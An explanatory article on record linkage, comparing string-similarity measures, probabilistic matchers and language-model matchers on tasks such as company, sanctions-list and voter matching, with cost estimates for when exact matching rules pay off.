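An exact join links only records with identical values in some field, while string-similarity measures score how alike two spellings are. Jaro–Winkler, a common measure, gives identical strings a score of 1. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, reports that "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97, although they are probably different people, while "Robert" and "Bob" score only 0.50.

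In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard way of combining evidence from several fields. For each field, let m be the probability that two records agree on it if they describe the same company, and u the probability that they agree on it if they don't. Agreement multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u).

Suppose a supplier is one of 10,001 companies in a registry, so the odds that any given company is the right one start at 1 to 10,000. Names are similar for 90% of true matches and 0.1% of other pairs, and towns are the same for 80% of true matches and 5% of other pairs.

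| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Similar names | 900 | 8% |
| Similar names, same town | 900 × 16 | 59% |
| Similar names, different towns | 900 × 0.21 | 2% |

The program links pairs that score above a threshold. Two widely used programs, fastLink and Splink, estimate m and u without known matches, by repeatedly guessing which pairs match and updating the estimates. *FlexRL* (2026) notes that the method usually assumes that fields agree or disagree independently of each other, both among matches and among non-matches. Town and postcode break this assumption because two companies in the same town are more likely to share a postcode, so counting both overstates the evidence.

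A trained matcher learns from pairs that people have labelled as matches or non-matches. A general language model needs no such training, since a user can ask it whether two records describe the same company. The program fuzzylink uses a language model to label some pairs, then trains a simpler statistical model on those labels to score the rest. Dasanaike's program, EnsembleLink, uses small language models and spelling comparisons to shortlist candidates for each record and choose the best one.

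### Results on the same records

Precision is the share of a matcher's links that are right, and recall is the share of true matches it finds. Researchers often combine them into a single score, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Dasanaike reports these F1 scores, in per cent:

| Task | Jaro–Winkler | fastLink | Splink | fuzzylink | EnsembleLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
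| Voters who changed address | 96.9 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Companies | 81.8 | 77.1 | 81.1 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Companies, with heavy noise added | 70.2 | 65.0 | 78.7 | 95.5 | 85.9 |
| Occupations from the 1940 US census | 35.7 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 65.9 | 53.9 |
| Names in six languages, matched to English | 35.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 66.6 | 75.9 |
| Summaries of bills, matched to the bills | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95.5 | 94.8 |

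Language models made almost no difference for the voters, whose names and birth years were in both files. In a separate simulation, fastLink and Splink beat EnsembleLink by about four to six points when voters used nicknames. "Bob" looks little like "Robert", but the two programs did well because the other fields still agreed. With more fields, all the methods improved and their scores converged. Language models helped most when the records had little text in common. For example, the name comparison could do little with Russian names until a program converted them to Latin letters. The Jaro–Winkler figure for the six languages includes this conversion.

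The scores for fuzzylink are from its normal use, in which the language model labels some of the pairs that fuzzylink has to link. When Dasanaike trained fuzzylink on other pairs from the same source, its score fell from 65.9 to 40.1 on occupations and from 66.6 to 49.3 on names in other languages. Dasanaike considers this the fairer comparison, but someone with a list to match would use the program the normal way. EnsembleLink's scores come from its own developer and need an independent test.

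Running fuzzylink on all the tasks cost about $245 in fees, only $2 of which was for matching voters. EnsembleLink has no fees and matched 1,000 voters against a million records in about ten minutes on one data-centre chip.

Programs with similar F1 scores can also differ in ways that matter to a user. When the programs linked one list of products to another, EnsembleLink had an F1 of 68.5 and fuzzylink 69.2. EnsembleLink had a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 65.6%, while fuzzylink had 89.1% and 56.6%. Suppose that each product has exactly one match, that a wrong link wastes 30 minutes, and that a product without a link takes 5 minutes to match by hand, as in the registry example. For every 100 products, the user would then spend about 820 minutes on wrong and missing links with EnsembleLink and 390 with fuzzylink, compared with 500 for matching them all by hand. Dasanaike set EnsembleLink's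 threshold to get the best F1, so a user in this situation should set it higher.

### Trained matchers and language models

Peeters, Steiner and Bizer, in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, compared untrained language models with two matchers trained on thousands of labelled pairs, RoBERTa and Ditto. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, and the best of them was GPT-4. These are its F1 scores with its best prompt for each dataset, next to those of whichever trained matcher did better:

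| Dataset | GPT-4, untrained | Better trained matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Products from many online shops | 89.6 | 84.9 |
| Products, Abt and Buy | 95.8 | 91.3 |
| Products, Walmart and Amazon | 89.7 | 87.0 |
| Software, Amazon and Google | 76.4 | 80.1 |
| Publications, DBLP and Google Scholar | 89.8 | 94.3 |
| Publications, DBLP and ACM | 98.4 | 99.1 |

The comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because the researchers tried ten prompts and the table gives the best result on each test. A user without labelled pairs wouldn't know which prompt to choose, and no single prompt was best for every model or dataset. On products from many shops, GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, scored 80.8 when asked whether two descriptions "refer to the same real-world product" but 21.4 when asked only whether they "match". The same change lowered GPT-4's score only from 88.4 to 83.7.

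The trained matchers did much worse on unfamiliar products. Ditto scored 84.9 on a dataset of products from many shops after training on that dataset, but between 29 and 49 after training on any of the other five. A company that trained a matcher on last year's suppliers could have a similar problem after buying a business in another industry.

Newer matchers built on language models are less fragile, but they can still fail on unfamiliar records. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, trained matchers in 1,215 runs on nine datasets. To decide whether two records matched, some used an added classifier and others replied "yes" or "no". With the largest model, those with a classifier averaged an F1 of 84.1, and those that replied in words averaged 87.7. GPT-4.1 mini scored 82.0 without this training.

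Most of the difference came from two datasets in which the test records differed from the training records. In one, a collection of books, 82% of the matching pairs in the test had combinations of fields that never appeared in training. The largest classifier found only 51% of the matches, although 95% of the links it made were right. The largest matcher that replied in words found 85% of the matches. When the researchers made the training and test records more alike, both found at least 95%. GPT-4.1 mini, which was given no training pairs, had the highest score on the original version of this dataset.

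The other dataset contained films. Different films almost never shared a title in the training data, but 29% of the non-matching pairs in the test data did. As the classifiers grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), their precision fell from 97% to 76%, because the larger ones relied more on titles. Recall stayed near 99%, so a user who checked only whether the matcher still found the matching films would have missed the drop in precision.

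#### What they cost

Zhang and colleagues estimate that their smallest classifier would need 52 minutes to judge a million pairs, and their largest 4.7 hours. Another program can reduce the number of pairs the classifier has to judge. If it shortlisted ten companies for each of the 10,000 suppliers, the smallest classifier could judge the resulting 100,000 pairs in about five minutes.

Based on Peeters and colleagues' figures, matching the same number of pairs at August 2024 prices would have cost about $474 with GPT-4 but $3 with a version of GPT-4o mini that they had trained for the task. Prices have since fallen sharply. The trained version scored 88.9 on products from many shops, almost as high as GPT-4.

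Training also requires labelled pairs. The smallest training set in that study had 2,500, excluding validation pairs. At a minute per pair, the clerk would need about 42 hours to label them, slightly longer than the 40 hours it takes to build the registry rule. A language model can label the pairs instead, but the matcher may then learn the language model's mistakes.

### Sanctions lists

Banks have to check their customers against sanctions lists, which often describe the same person in different ways. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested matchers on samples from 755,540 pairs of records. Analysts at OpenSanctions, which combines such lists, had judged most of the pairs. The program OpenSanctions had been using, which the paper calls rule-based, is a statistical formula with 18 inputs, such as the similarity of names and dates.

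| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' earlier program | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, run locally | 98.6% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% |

The earlier program's F1 is less impressive than it looks, because about 77% of the pairs are matches and a program that always answered "same" would have an F1 of 87%. OpenSanctions had merged a third of the pairs automatically, and these are all matches, which raises every program's score. The earlier program's low precision was partly deliberate, because OpenSanctions had set its threshold low so that analysts would see nearly every possible match.

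The programs made different kinds of mistakes. The earlier one gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, although their national identity numbers and fathers' names differed. Language models were more likely to miss a match if the names were in different alphabets, or to reject one because two dates were a day apart. The models were also slow when run locally. The faster one took about 25 seconds a pair and the DeepSeek model about 70, so 10,000 pairs would take about three days with the first and eight with the second.

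### Inferring ethnicity from names

Researchers who study racial gaps in voter turnout, for example, often have voters' names but not their race. In the United States, they usually estimate race with a purpose-built formula called BISG. For each racial group, it multiplies the share of people with the voter's surname who belong to the group by the share of the group who live in the voter's area. It then picks the group with the highest result. Some versions also use first and middle names.

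Dasanaike ran BISG and several language models on the same 10,000 voters in each of two states, with equal numbers from four groups. In Florida, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 83.8% of voters correctly, compared with 78.0% for BISG with all names.

| Group in Florida | Gemini 3.0 Flash | BISG with all names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Black | 81.7% | 67.0% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 93.1% |
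| Asian | 72.8% | 60.4% |

Gemini's advantage depends on the mix of voters. At these rates, both methods would classify about 88% of voters correctly in an electorate that was 65% White, 20% Hispanic, 13% Black and 2% Asian. BISG would still misidentify many more Black voters than Gemini, which could distort an estimate of the gap between Black and White turnout.

The choice of model matters too. Dasanaike tested 35 models in four states, each with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat BISG with all names in every state. More reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% of voters correctly without reasoning but only 33% with a lot of it, because it then labelled nearly everyone White.

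BISG also needs surname and population tables that many countries don't have. In Lebanon, Gemini 3.0 Flash used voters' names and regions to predict which of seven religious sects they belonged to, and was right 66.5% of the time. That may not be accurate enough for every study, but someone would have to collect the data before a purpose-built formula could be used.

### Adding rules to a language model

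One way to combine the approaches is to include matching rules in the prompt. Peeters and colleagues tried this with rules written by people and rules that GPT-4 derived from examples. With either kind, GPT-4 did slightly worse on all six datasets than with its best prompt alone. Mixtral, the weakest model in the study, improved on all six, by 3 to 17 points. But a model can misapply the rules in its prompt, so they don't provide a guarantee.

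A company that wants the guarantee has to run the rule first and give the matcher only the names left over. How much this saves depends on whether the two methods succeed on the same inputs.

General matchers often find the same matches as exact ones. In Gupta's data on US government suppliers and their parent companies, 55% of the true links were between identical names. An exact comparison found all of these, and so did a small language model that compares meanings. The model found about 70% of all the links, but only about a third of those between names that weren't identical. Someone who used the exact comparison first should therefore have expected the model to find about a third of the remaining links, not 70%.

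A rule can even be less accurate than the matcher on the inputs the rule covers. In the census test, fuzzylink chose the right official title for 85% of the occupations that were spelled almost exactly like an official title, and for 48% of the others. The official title with the most similar spelling was right for only 45.5% of the first group, so a rule that accepted near-identical spellings would have added errors.

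### When an exact rule pays for itself

If all 1,000 hard names are among the 4,000 that the registry rule leaves for the matcher, the matcher gets 11% of those 4,000 wrong instead of 5%, because the rule has already handled most of the easy names. The rule then prevents only 60 errors, so spending 2,400 minutes to build it saves time overall only if each error would waste more than 40 minutes.

In general, a rule with scope s saves

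N · s · e_s · L

minutes on a list of N names, where e_s is the matcher's error rate on the names the rule covers and L is the time an error wastes. The matcher's average error rate doesn't appear in the formula. A rule is worth much more if it covers names the matcher gets wrong:

| Hard names among the 6,000 the rule covers | Errors prevented | Matcher's error rate on the leftovers | Rule pays if an error costs more than |
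|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 11% | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 80 | 10.5% | 30 minutes |
| 600 (an even spread) | 300 | 5% | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 460 | 1% | 5 minutes |

When each error wastes 30 minutes, the rule saves as much time as it requires if it covers just 50 of the 1,000 hard names. Even if it covers none of them, it would save more time than it requires on a list of more than about 13,300 names, or on repeated lists that add up to that many.

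The rule also helps identify the names worth checking, which are the 4,000 it doesn't cover. The matcher gets 11% of these wrong, so a one-minute check of each name saves time if the clerk still catches 70% of errors. Checking them would take 9,500 minutes, including corrections and time lost to missed errors, while accepting the matcher's answers would lose 13,200. Adding the time spent building the rule brings the total to 11,900 minutes, compared with 15,000 for accepting the matcher's answers on the whole list.

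But the company could get this benefit without building the rule. It could use the matcher on every name and have the clerk check only the suppliers that gave no registration number, since the missing number would identify the hard names with no extra work. The matcher's 60 errors on the other 6,000 names would lose 1,800 minutes, so the total would be 11,300 minutes.

To find out whether a rule is worth building, the company could count how many of the matcher's errors in its audit involved suppliers with a registration number. A rule is more likely to be worthwhile if several companies share a name, because the matcher often confuses them and a registration number tells them apart. Comparing identity numbers exactly would also have separated the two Khalid Mehmoods.

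The company could also use exact matching only where errors do the most harm. In Gupta's data, 1% of the links between suppliers and parents accounted for 77% of the money. Getting and looking up the registration numbers of the company's 100 largest suppliers would take the clerk 500 minutes, at 5 minutes each. At the average error rate of 5%, this would prevent about five errors, so it would be worthwhile if misdirecting one of these payments would take up more than 100 minutes of the company's time.
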